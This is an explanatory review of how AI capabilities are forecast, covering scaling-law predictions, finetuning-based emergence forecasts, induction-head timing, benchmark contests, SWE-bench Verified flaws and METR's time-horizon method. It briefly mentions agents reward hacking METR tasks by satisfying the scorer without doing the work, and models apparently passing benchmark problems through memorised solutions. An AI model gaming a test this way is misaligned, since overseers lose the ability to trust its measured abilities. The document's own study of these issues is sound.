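For a single problem with a pass rate of 1%, the left side is 4.6. As it halves repeatedly, the pass rate rises to 10%, then 32%, then 56%. The regular decline in the transformed number corresponds to a steep rise in the pass rate, which is what programmers care about.

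OpenAI sorted the problems into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. It published the curve for the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate, and reported that the forecasts for four of the other five were almost as accurate. The exception was the easiest group, on which GPT-4 did worse than predicted. One might have expected that group to be the safest to extrapolate, since smaller models had done best on it.

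OpenAI left the 15 hardest problems out of the forecast. Very low pass rates are difficult or impossible to estimate, so it restricted the fit to problems that every model used in the fit had solved at least once, given many attempts. The result is therefore good evidence that a forecaster can predict how fast a weak ability will grow, at least within one company that trains a series of models in the same way. It provides no evidence about abilities that the smaller models lacked entirely.

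OpenAI also gave an example of a trend that would have misled people. On a task called Hindsight Neglect, which tests whether a model judges a bet by its odds or by its outcome, larger models had done worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

Later attempts at this kind of forecast show some of its limits. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) used small models to predict the pass rate of a larger, existing model. The predictions were useful only when the small models were within a factor of about 100 of the larger model's compute. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) compared two kinds of curve. One had a lower relative error on HumanEval (5% against 8%) but a higher one on a second coding benchmark (13% against 7%). These errors are small, but a forecaster couldn't have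 known beforehand which curve to choose.

### Finetuning as an early signal

In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tried to predict when models would start to succeed at a task on which every available model still performed at chance, a case OpenAI had left out.

Snell and colleagues' method relies on finetuning, which means training an existing model further on examples of one task. A finetuned model starts to succeed at a higher loss, and so at a smaller scale, than one that sees only a few examples in its prompt. Training on more examples lowers the required scale further. They therefore finetuned weak models on different amounts of data, found the loss at which success begins for each amount, and extrapolated to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt.

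They described performance as a flat line with a bend:

performance = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

Here L is the model's loss, B is the chance score and E is the loss at which improvement starts. They modelled E as a function of the number of finetuning examples, D, using E(D) = k × (ln D)^α + C, where k, α and C are fitted constants (this C isn't compute). Setting D to the number of examples in the prompt gives the prediction.

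To check it, they fitted the curve to versions of OpenLLaMA, an open model, with 3 billion parameters, and compared the result with the 7- and 13-billion versions. On all four benchmarks they tried, the predicted bend was within 0.1 nats of the true one. They then withheld the stronger 3-billion checkpoints to see how early the method would have worked:

| Benchmark | Compute at the real bend, relative to the models behind the forecast |
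|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (grammatical or not?) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 1.9 times |

These forecasts are stated in compute, so turning them into dates requires knowing when someone will use that much. If a developer's training runs grew fourfold a year, the method would give about a year's warning for MMLU and under six months for CommonsenseQA. The thousandfold range of OpenAI's HumanEval forecast would correspond to about five years at that rate. Snell and colleagues also compare their results with OpenAI's in terms of compute and say theirs fall far short, though they are working on a harder problem.

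A tolerance of 0.1 nats can also allow a large error in model size. In another experiment, the researchers tested Meta's LLaMA 2 models on APPS, a difficult coding benchmark where even the 70-billion-parameter model solved only 0.16% of problems. They predicted that success would begin about 0.15 nats beyond that model, at about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. At that scale, 0.15 nats therefore corresponded to more than a fourfold increase in size. Nobody could check the prediction because no LLaMA 2 model that large existed.

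The four successful tests were also retrospective. Snell and colleagues already had the larger models' results, and they chose the form of E(D) partly because it did best on those same four benchmarks. I trust the general finding, that finetuning makes an ability appear earlier, more than the exact lead times.

### How often task scores follow a curve

Researchers who study HumanEval or MMLU have picked benchmarks on which models eventually improved. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie et al., 2025) instead used models and data from earlier studies to examine how often task scores follow a predictable curve. More often than not, it found no predictable scaling law. Some scores rose and then fell, some had no trend and some jumped. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), which reviews this literature, puts the share of tasks that scaled reliably at 39%.

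The pattern could also change with the training text, the text used to measure loss, or the experimental setup. Lourie and colleagues therefore advise researchers to check that a task scales predictably in their own setting before relying on the trend. They add that better measurement might overcome some of the difficulty, so the 39% found with the practices of the time may not be a permanent limit.

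Loss remains a fairly good guide to ability when models share the same training data. *Small-Scale Experiments* reports work from 2025 in which models trained on the same data had the same capabilities at the same loss, even when they differed in size, architecture or the way they split text into tokens. Snell and colleagues had earlier compared two versions of OpenLLaMA trained on different data, and found that the second began to succeed on MMLU at a higher loss than the first, measured on the same test text.

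This limits what outsiders can do with a critical loss. When a company changes its data between models, the threshold also moves, and outsiders usually don't know how the data changed.

### Forecasting a single training run

Two models with the same data and design can acquire an ability at different points in training. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) trained ten copies of a model at each of several sizes, varying only the random seed, which determines settings such as the starting weights. The training step at which the right answer became the model's top choice differed from copy to copy. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found that small models learning addition fell into separate clusters of good and bad performers, even when performance was measured with a continuous score. A curve fitted to average results therefore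 can't be used to predict which cluster a new run will fall into.

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tried to predict when induction would emerge in each training run separately, by looking inside the model while it trained. Induction is the ability to continue a pattern that occurred earlier in the text. For example, if "Ada Lovelace" has already appeared and "Ada" appears again, a model with this ability predicts "Lovelace".

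Researchers know a good deal about how language models continue a repeated sequence. Kendiukhov (2025), in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, explains that this takes two attention heads, components that let a model draw on earlier tokens. A previous-token head, which forms first, links each token to the one before it. An induction head then uses those links to find what followed the current token the last time it appeared. The review also describes a study of 34 models in which every model with more than one layer developed this ability abruptly during training.

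Howe used the previous-token head as an alarm for induction. In the main experiment, Howe trained 45 small models on an artificial language. Thirty were two-layer models that differed only in their random seeds and were trained on text with repeated passages. The other 15 were controls that could not learn induction, ten because their training text had no repetition and five because they had only one layer. Any alarm in a control run would count as a false alarm.

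The 30 normal models acquired induction between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The alarm went off a median of 975 steps before that, or about 15% of the training steps up to that point. Models with earlier alarms almost always acquired the ability earlier (rank correlation 0.977). The alarm did not go off for any of the 15 controls.

A rule based on the training loss ranked the runs equally well, but its median warning was only 50 steps, so it mostly detected the jump as it happened. Howe had registered rank correlation as the only measure of success, and reports that the prediction of beating the loss rule failed on this measure. The gradual improvement in copying before the jump had essentially no correlation with the jump's timing. This is discouraging for attempts to use early test scores alone to predict when a jump will come.

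To turn alarms into forecasts, Howe used 15 of the runs to set an interval that should contain the event 90% of the time. It was 300 steps wide, and all 15 remaining runs fell inside. The fair comparison is with someone who knew only the general range, which was 1,750 steps wide, so the alarm cut the uncertainty to about a sixth. Howe then fixed the rule, recorded it publicly and tried it on new settings:

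| Blind test | Runs inside the predicted interval | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Wider model, less repetition in the text | 10 of 10 | 0 of 3 |
| A different artificial language | 9 of 10 | 0 of 3 |
| New learning rate, with a revised rule | 5 of 5 | none |

The original rule needed revising because it failed when Howe changed the training settings. Halving the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step, made the gap between the alarm and the ability 2.27 times as long. Halving the number of examples per step had almost the same effect. Looking back over 80 runs, Howe found that the alarm came at a roughly constant fraction of the training time before the ability appeared, about 84%. The new rule therefore multiplied the time of the alarm by between 1.11 and 1.36 to predict when the ability would appear.

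That rule is more robust but much less precise. An alarm at step 5,500 now gives an interval from about 6,100 to 7,500, which is more than four times as wide as before and nearly as wide as the full range among the original 30 runs. Most of the precision in the first result depended on observing many runs with the same settings.

Howe also built a language designed to trigger false alarms, in which attending to the previous token is useful on its own. All ten control runs in that language set off the alarm. Requiring some improvement in copying at the same time removed the false alarms, and in runs where the model did learn induction, the combined signal gave a median warning of 1,900 steps. With this added requirement, Howe counts no false alarms in 33 control runs across the project. The true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 9%, and adding the requirement depended on knowing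 how the ability works.

Howe is unusually open about the study's failures. An earlier part covered 466 runs of a different kind of sudden learning. In those runs, alarm thresholds from one domain didn't work in another, and a promising signal that needed no knowledge of the mechanism failed its registered test. A weakness of the registration is that no third party held the predictions, which Howe recorded in time-stamped entries in a personal public repository.

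This work does not extend to frontier training. The models in the timing experiments had two layers, and the work needed only one consumer graphics card. Howe also examined published checkpoints from three families of real language models, with up to about a billion parameters, and the previous-token head appeared before induction in all of them. But the checkpoints were too far apart to date either change closely. In OLMo-2, for example, the head was present after 1 billion tokens of training and induction had appeared by 21 billion. Each family also had only one run per configuration, which is too few to test forecasts for individual runs.

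According to Howe, a frontier lab would need to know which internal structure comes before the ability, and nobody knows this for most worrying abilities. The lab would also need control runs in which the model can't acquire the ability, and repeated runs for calibration, whereas a lab usually trains its largest model once. Even if a lab had all of this and the 84% figure held, it would get about two weeks' notice of an ability that appeared at the end of a three-month training run.

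## Forecasts of benchmark scores and how they turned out

Most forecasters can't see a company's training runs, so they work from published benchmark scores. Since 2021, some have predicted what those scores would be by specific dates. Benchmark scores are easier to forecast than usefulness because the scoring rule defines success in advance. Results are now available for most of these forecasts.

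### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021 the research group of Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, opened a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) describes the design and first results. Forecasters predicted the best score any system would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. The benchmarks were MATH (competition mathematics with free-form answers), MMLU (the exam questions in the previous section), a video recognition test, and an image recognition test using pictures altered to fool the model.

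Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool spread over the four years, with more money for the later dates. Between 60 and 70 people took part, so the average forecaster could expect about $80 per benchmark. Forecasters submitted full probability distributions. Such contests typically pay by a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters earn the most, on average, by reporting the probabilities they believe.

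| Forecast, made August–September 2021 | Predicted | Actual | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% | 38 points too low |
| MMLU, June 2022 | 57.1% | 67.5% | 10 points too low |
| Video recognition, June 2022 | 73.0% | 75.3% | 2 points too low |
| Altered images, June 2022 | 70.4% | 66.6% | 4 points too high |
| MATH, June 2023 | 21% | 69.6% | 49 points too low |
| MATH, June 2025 | 52% | 94.8% by January 2025 | at least 43 points too low |

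The best scores when the contest opened were about 7% on MATH and 44% on MMLU. Both 2022 results fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals, and a 90% interval should miss only one time in ten. By mid-2022, models had reached roughly the MATH score that forecasters expected for mid-2025. The last figure in the table comes from Barnett (2021), *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, a question on the forecasting site Metaculus.

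The first MATH result, 50.3%, came from Minerva, a language model with extra training on mathematical text. Its developers announced it on 30 June 2022, the day the forecasts closed. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, puts the previous record at 7%, so the forecast of 12.7% would have been slightly too high if the deadline had been a day earlier.

Small prizes and an interface that limited how wide a distribution could be may have hurt the Hypermind forecasts. But Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a MATH forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a good track record, which used software without that limit. The score reached in 2022 was already at about the 75th percentile of Samotsvety's forecast for 2026. Steinhardt was surprised too. When the contest opened, he had found the prediction of more than 50% by 2025 surprisingly high.

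### What a trend line would have said

In 2021, forecasters had hardly any trend to extrapolate on MATH. Its creators had found that accuracy rose very slowly with model size, and wrote that substantial progress would need better algorithms if this continued. A forecaster who extrapolated that curve would have predicted almost no improvement from scale and done worse than the Hypermind crowd. A reader of Steinhardt's first post suggested looking instead at how scores on other new benchmarks had changed. On one of them, Lambada, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of publication, very close to the rise later seen on MATH.

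By July 2022, each benchmark had two data points. A simple way to extend them is to assume that the odds of a correct answer keep multiplying by the same factor each year, which produces an S-shaped curve. For June 2023, this method gives about 86% on MMLU, almost exactly what GPT-4 scored, and about 95% on MATH, roughly 25 percentage points above the actual score of 69.6%.

Steinhardt tried a different method for 2023. He listed the likely sources of improvement on MATH, such as larger models and better fine-tuning, and estimated how much each would add. He could easily imagine a total gain of 14 points, and by his count the actual gain was 18. The MATH result was at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th. Some of this accuracy came from errors that cancelled out, since he had forgotten that larger models would also get more training data. Still, he identified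 most of the real causes in advance, which can't be done by extrapolating a curve.

The Metaculus crowd did slightly better than Steinhardt, but the Hypermind crowd's MMLU forecast was far off for a second year. In July 2022, its median forecast for June 2023 was 72.5%, although Steinhardt had pointed out that combining two existing models would already give 74.2%.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament, in which AI experts and superforecasters (generalists with strong records) forecast benchmark scores for 2024. At first the superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that the score on MATH would exceed 55%, apparently because many of them hadn't allowed for Minerva. The experts' final median forecast was about 80%. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, scores on MATH, MMLU and a third language benchmark were significantly higher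 than expected, and the superforecasters underestimated progress the most.

These forecasts were mostly made by people, who may or may not have used a trend. David Owen tested trends directly in *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024). He fitted curves relating compute to BIG-Bench scores and checked them on models trained with about ten times more compute. The typical error was 6 percentage points for the average score over a hard subset of tasks and 18 points for a single task. Averaging reduces the error because scores jump early on some tasks and late on others, so the effects partly cancel.

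An error of 18 points is serious for anyone who cares about one task. If the score is rising by 20 points a year, the error equals nearly a year of progress, and much more than that when the score is barely rising.

Better methods may reduce such errors. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trained a neural network to predict a model's later scores from its earlier ones, without assuming any particular curve. Its average error over 66 tasks was 2.0 points, compared with 3.6 for a standard S-curve. These errors are much smaller than Owen's, but they come from checkpoints of openly available models, and the network was given each model's earlier scores. Forecasters have no earlier scores for next year's frontier model.

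### Two forecasts for the end of 2025

By the winter of 2024–25, forecasters had several years of scores to work with. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, compared six ways of extrapolating them. They chose a method with two steps:

1. Fit a straight line from release date to a general measure of ability: Elo = c × date + d.
2. Fit an S-curve from that measure to the benchmark: score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a × Elo + b))).

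The letters a to d are fitted constants. The Elo rating works as in chess, except that the "games" are comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a site where people see two models' answers and pick the better one. The first step uses only the best models at each date, and the second uses all of them. Using Elo as an intermediate step lets a forecaster fit the S-curve to many ordinary models instead of only the few best.

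They backtested the method on 38 models and six benchmarks by fitting it to older models and predicting the scores of newer ones. Its predictions for the best models were typically off by 9.5 points, compared with 12.5 for a curve fitted directly to scores by release date. A variant that replaced Elo with a summary of several benchmark scores had a slightly smaller error of 8.2 points, but the necessary scores weren't available for all frontier models. With either measure, predictions from training compute were worse than predictions from release date, probably because release date also reflects improvements in algorithms. Some of the test windows were only two months long, so the backtest is weak evidence about the accuracy of forecasts a year ahead.

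Around the same time, AI Digest, which publishes explainers about AI, ran a public survey asking for forecasts of benchmark scores at the end of 2025. It was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and drew 421 respondents (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*). Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the outcomes. The two sets of forecasts overlap on three benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified (fixing reported bugs in real Python projects), Cybench (professional hacking competitions) and RE-Bench (machine-learning engineering, where 1 is the experts' reference score). The survey also covered OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer desktop) and FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems).

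| Benchmark | Survey median, winter 2024–25, for December 2025 | Pimpale and colleagues, February 2025, for January 2026 | Actual, end of 2025 | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 87% | 80.9% | both too high |
| Cybench | 62% | 66% | 82% | both too low |
| RE-Bench | 1.1 | 0.73 | 1.13 | survey close, trend too low |
| OSWorld | 60% | none | 72.6% | too low |
| FrontierMath | 40% | none | 40.7% | close |

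This is a large improvement on 2021. The survey's worst miss was 20 points, and its errors went in both directions. Respondents could also give 80% intervals, and an average of 81% of these contained the result across the five benchmarks. That is good calibration, but fewer than half of the respondents gave usable intervals, and five outcomes in one year are a small test. The respondents were also unusual in that half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030.

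Crowd forecasts based on judgement and formula forecasts based on two fitted curves had nearly the same errors on SWE-bench Verified and Cybench. The AI 2027 scenario was also too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified. It predicted 85% by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%, according to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). When such different methods err in the same direction, the benchmark or the data is a more likely cause than the method.

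Part of the error in the Cybench forecast came from an outdated starting score. The organisers told respondents that the best score was 35%, but later learned that the US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% with OpenAI's o1. The median forecast of 62% implied that the odds of solving a task would triple. Tripling the odds from 45% instead gives 71%, so the outdated figure could explain almost half of the error. Some respondents also doubted that companies would publish high scores on a hacking test, which is a separate issue from capability.

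The RE-Bench comparison is a less fair test of the trend, because the survey's starting scores included the best of as many as 128 attempts, while Pimpale and colleagues used METR results obtained with little effort to get the most out of each model.

That kind of effort, called elicitation, makes a big difference to scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with the simple tools that Pimpale and colleagues gave it, and 62% with the best publicly known setup. They therefore published two forecasts for January 2026, 54% for the simple setup and 87% for the best one. Any question about when AI will reach a given score has to specify the level of elicitation.

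### From scores to dates

Pimpale and colleagues also used their curves to predict when scores would reach 90%. With the best setup, they expected this on SWE-bench Verified around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. With the simple setup, they expected it in January 2028. On Cybench, they expected it around December 2026, with an interval from April 2026 to April 2029.

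The intervals for these dates are two and three years wide, even though everyone knows the exact threshold. They are at least as wide as the window from tenfold uncertainty about a time-horizon threshold, and forecasters who don't know the threshold have to add the two uncertainties together.

RE-Bench had the widest interval. The central date for matching the expert score was December 2026, with an interval from August 2025 to May 2033. AI systems matched the score by the end of 2025, about a year before the central date. This was within the interval, near its early end, but someone planning for December 2026 would have been unprepared.

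The intervals also stretched further into the future than towards the present, so the method assigned more probability to long delays than to early arrivals. Pimpale and colleagues warned that progress might be faster than they forecast, because they had fitted the method almost entirely to models from before "reasoning" models, which use much more computation on each answer.

### FrontierMath's jump

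The effect of reasoning models was already visible in FrontierMath scores. When Epoch AI released the benchmark in November 2024, the best models solved 2% of the problems. In December OpenAI announced that o3, a reasoning model, had scored about 25%.

No curve fitted to the earlier scores would have predicted o3's score, because they were all 1% or 2% and contained almost no information about the rate of improvement. The survey was open when o3's score was announced, which makes it a natural experiment. Among people who answered before the announcement, the median forecast for the end of 2025 was lower than the score o3 achieved in 2024.

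People who answered afterwards overestimated the eventual result. Epoch AI puts their median about 10 points above it and the earlier group's about 30 points below. The survey's overall median of 40%, which nearly matches the result in the table, pools the two groups, so some of its accuracy probably comes from their errors offsetting each other rather than from foresight.

The overshoot is understandable, because the odds of solving a problem rose about sixteenfold between November and December 2024 and then only doubled over the next year. Anyone who projected the jump forward would have expected the benchmark to be nearly solved within months. Epoch AI's reviewer had expected a score clearly above 50% by the end of 2025 and thought 75% was a reasonable forecast.

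Some of the jump came from how the score was measured. The 25% was OpenAI's own result, while Epoch AI's highest score for o3 was 18.7%. OpenAI had also commissioned the benchmark and had access to all but 50 of the problems and solutions. Using the lower figure, the odds still rose elevenfold in about a month and threefold in the following year, so the basic pattern remains.

The score rose from 2% to about 41% over thirteen months, and more than half of the rise came in the first month. A smooth curve could describe the thirteen-month rise well enough afterwards, but short-run extrapolation failed, which is a serious problem for a forecaster who needs a date.

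### How a benchmark stops being useful

Even a reliable benchmark trend must level off, because scores can't exceed 100%. On the S-curve that Pimpale and colleagues used, doubling the odds of success raises a score from 50% to 67%, but only from 95% to 97%. A benchmark is saturated when the best models solve nearly everything on it, and small differences between their scores may then come from luck or mistakes in the answer key. MATH was close to saturation at the start of 2025, although forecasters had expected it to be half solved by the middle of that year.

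Problems with SWE-bench Verified appeared earlier. OpenAI released it in August 2024 as a selection of 500 problems from an older benchmark, each checked by three software engineers. In February 2026 the company announced that it had stopped reporting scores on it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) notes that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and raises the question of whether the remaining failures were due to the models' limitations.

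OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model hadn't consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or the problem description in 59.4% of them. Some tests rejected correct solutions that didn't use a particular implementation. For example, one required a function name that the description never mentioned. Other tests checked for features that the description didn't ask for.

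That makes about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved every sound problem and none of the faulty ones would score about 84%, so the forecasts of 87% and 88% were higher than a model could easily reach through legitimate problem-solving. In its review of the survey, Epoch AI had found it "slightly puzzling" that scores stopped near 80%, since it believed that only 5–10% of the problems were faulty and that various models had between them solved 87%. OpenAI's audit suggests that Epoch AI's estimate of faulty problems was likely too low, and contamination may explain how the models had between them solved 87%.

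Contamination means a model has seen test problems or their solutions during training. The SWE-bench problems come from public code, which companies also use as training data. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. In one case, Gemini did so when given only the problem's ID number.

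GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter that the description didn't mention, and the model's written reasoning referred to the software version that had introduced it. Faulty tests lower a capable model's score, while contamination raises the score of a model that has seen the answers. A forecaster who extends the curve is predicting the combined effect of both and any real improvement in coding.

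The conditions of a test can change as well. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, which now labels the benchmark "Flawed", the software in which models work on the problems had a major upgrade in February 2026. Scores rose significantly when Epoch AI re-ran the same key models. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so the survey's respondents had forecast scores on a noticeably different test from the one used to judge their forecasts.

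OpenAI's announcement came about a month before Pimpale and colleagues' central forecast date for 90% on SWE-bench Verified. By then, reaching 90% was no longer a good guide to whether a model had become much better at programming.

### What a correct score leaves out

Even a correct forecast of a benchmark score doesn't establish what people will be able to do with a model that reaches it. Pimpale and colleagues called 90% an arbitrary marker of strong performance. Nothing in the test implies that a programmer would find an agent useless at 75% and useful at 90%. RE-Bench's expert score looks more meaningful, but Epoch AI points out that the benchmark's tasks are tidy and give quick feedback, whereas real AI research involves many parallel tasks and millions of lines of code.

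The survey offers a small test of this, because it also asked respondents to forecast the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025. Revenue is a crude measure of usefulness, but it does show that customers think the products are worth paying for. The median forecast was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Only 58% of respondents' 80% intervals contained the actual figure, a lower share than on any of the benchmarks.

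Part of this error, too, came from an outdated starting value. The survey gave the companies' revenue as $4.7 billion, using an OpenAI figure from August 2024, but by December the total was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to grow two- to threefold a year, and even tripling the correct figure gives only $19 billion. The same respondents forecast the models' scores fairly well, but their revenue forecasts were far off.

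Accurate benchmark forecasts also don't settle longer-range predictions. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* notes that the respondents were about right on benchmarks and had a median date of 2030 for human-level AI, which would "naively indicate" that the world is on track for 2030. But respondents who expected human-level AI after 2030 did just as well on the benchmarks as those who expected it sooner.

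SWE-bench Verified shows the same gap over a much shorter period. In the six months that OpenAI described as a slowdown, the score rose from about 75% to 80.9%. Those months include December 2025, when Karpathy says coding agents changed. Even an exact forecast of the 80.9% score would not have indicated that this change was coming.

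## METR's time-horizon curve: how it is made and what it predicted

SWE-bench Verified scores did not show the change of late 2025, partly because the scale stops at 100% and partly because a percentage of bugs fixed doesn't correspond to any piece of work an employer would delegate. METR's time horizon avoids both problems because it has no upper limit and is measured in hours of skilled human work.

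### How METR calculates a horizon

The method needs a set of tasks that a program can score. Kwa and colleagues started with 170 tasks, of which 66 were single steps that take a person between one and 30 seconds, 97 were software tasks that take from about a minute to 30 hours, and seven were machine-learning research problems that take at least eight hours. An easy task might be to find a fact on Wikipedia, and a harder one might be to train a classifier.

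METR then times people on the tasks. It hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the agents, and asks them to work as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so successful attempts of one, two and four hours make a two-hour task. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that there are typically about four attempts per task. METR had no valid times for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

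Next, an agent attempts every task six times, within limits on time and on how much text it can process. Reviewers look for reward hacks, in which the agent satisfies the scoring program without doing the work, and correct the scores where necessary.

That produces upwards of a thousand results, each a success or a failure on a task of known length. METR fits a logistic curve to them:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log2(t)

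Here p is the agent's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, and α and β are constants fitted separately for each model. Each doubling of t lowers the log-odds of success by β. The 50% horizon is the value of t at which p is 0.5. The left side is then zero, so the horizon equals 2^(α/β).

METR then plots each model's horizon against its release date. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the fit does not use release dates, so the exponential growth is a finding rather than a product of the formula.

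The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an agent can work alone. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Giving a model many small jobs in a row doesn't lengthen its horizon, because METR would count 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times.

### Why the 80% horizon is so much shorter

METR's August 2025 reading for GPT-5 was 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success but only 25 minutes at 80%, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. At 80%, the odds are four to one, so the formula puts the 80% horizon at the 50% horizon divided by 2^(ln(4)/β). GPT-5's two readings imply that β is about 0.57. Each doubling of a task's length therefore cuts GPT-5's odds of success by about 43%, which gives the following curve:

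| Human time for the task | GPT-5's predicted success |
|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 99% |
| 4 minutes | 95% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 9 hours | 25% |
| 30 hours | 11% |

The slope is gentle because tasks of the same length vary widely in difficulty. To raise the success rate from 50% to 80%, a user has to choose much shorter tasks, few of which the model always fails.

The 80% reading also depends on the rest of the curve, because the curve has only two constants and its top and bottom can't move separately. If a new model solves more of the longest tasks and does exactly as well as its predecessor on the rest, the fitted slope becomes flatter. The 80% horizon can then fall even though the new model does no worse on any tasks.

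On GPT-5's curve, the 99% horizon would be about half a minute. METR doesn't report this figure for any model. Measuring it would require many more very short tasks, which are harder to design and time. One of the method's authors estimates that this would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each length range, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% were faulty, no model could score above 98% at any length, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

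This gap matters for predicting when AI will cross a threshold, because some work is only worth automating at a success rate of 98% or more. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to grow at a similar pace, since the 50% and 80% trends are so alike. Nobody has the data to check that, or to check whether GPT-5's curve holds as far out as 99%. If both assumptions are right, the 99% horizon will reach any given length about eight doublings after the 50% horizon, which is nearly three years at four months per doubling and almost five years at seven months.

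### From the first line to the faster one

In the March 2025 paper, the horizon rose from about two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That is a 1,500-fold increase, or 10.6 doublings in six years, which agrees with the headline figure of one doubling every seven months. An exponential fitted the points much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. Kwa and colleagues attributed the growth mainly to models becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes, reasoning logically and using tools.

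METR concluded that within five years AI systems could automate many software tasks that take a person a month, provided that the results carried over to real work. Its central date for a one-month (167-hour) horizon was mid-2029, and extending the steeper trend through recent models gave 2027. One of the METR authors later commented that the paper didn't include a forecast with an accelerating trend because it would have required guessing whether the pace rises by 10% or 20% per doubling. The author added that the existing dates, 2027 and 2029–2030, already roughly bracketed their uncertainty.

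The record since then looks like this, with the entries from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5 taken from METR's revised measurements of January 2026:

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Top of interval ÷ bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | 4.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours | 3.3 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours | 2.7 |
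| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 12.5 |

These readings allow a rough test of the original forecast. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one-hour time horizon, a seven-month doubling time gives 2.4 hours by November 2025 and 3.1 hours by February 2026. The November reading was more than twice as high as predicted and the February reading almost four times as high, and both predictions fall below the readings' 95% intervals. A four-month doubling time gives 4.8 and 7.3 hours, both within the intervals.

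Within a year of publication, the headline trend had underestimated progress, while the steeper alternative had predicted it well. That would have been hard to foresee in March 2025. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a forecasting post from early 2026, only six data points supported the idea that progress had sped up in 2024.

METR's revision of January 2026, Time Horizon 1.1, also changed the estimated pace. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, for a total of 228. It re-measured 14 models and kept the old readings for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The doubling times, in days, came out as follows:

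| Models included in the fit | Original tasks | Revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 195.8 | 196.5 |
| 2023 onwards | 165.3 | 130.8 |
| 2024 onwards | 108.9 | 88.6 |

When METR revised its tasks, the long-run doubling time hardly changed, but the doubling time since 2023 fell by a fifth, even though the models were mostly the same. The measured horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty and therefore show a slightly different trend. A forecast based on the recent pace therefore depends partly on METR's choice of tasks.

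The choice of starting year has a much larger effect. Extending the trend from Opus 4.5's time horizon of 5.3 hours to the end of 2026 gives about 22 hours at the pace since 2019, 45 hours at the pace since 2023 and 124 hours at the pace since 2024. The doubling times behind all three figures come from the same METR post.

### Running out of long tasks

Opus 4.6's interval is so wide because METR needs plenty of tasks that a model usually fails to find where its success rate falls to 50%, and the suite had few left for Opus 4.6. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Ajeya Cotra's post of March 2026, counts 19 software tasks in the suite that would take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. The interval spans 3.6 doublings, or well over a year of progress at the pace since 2023.

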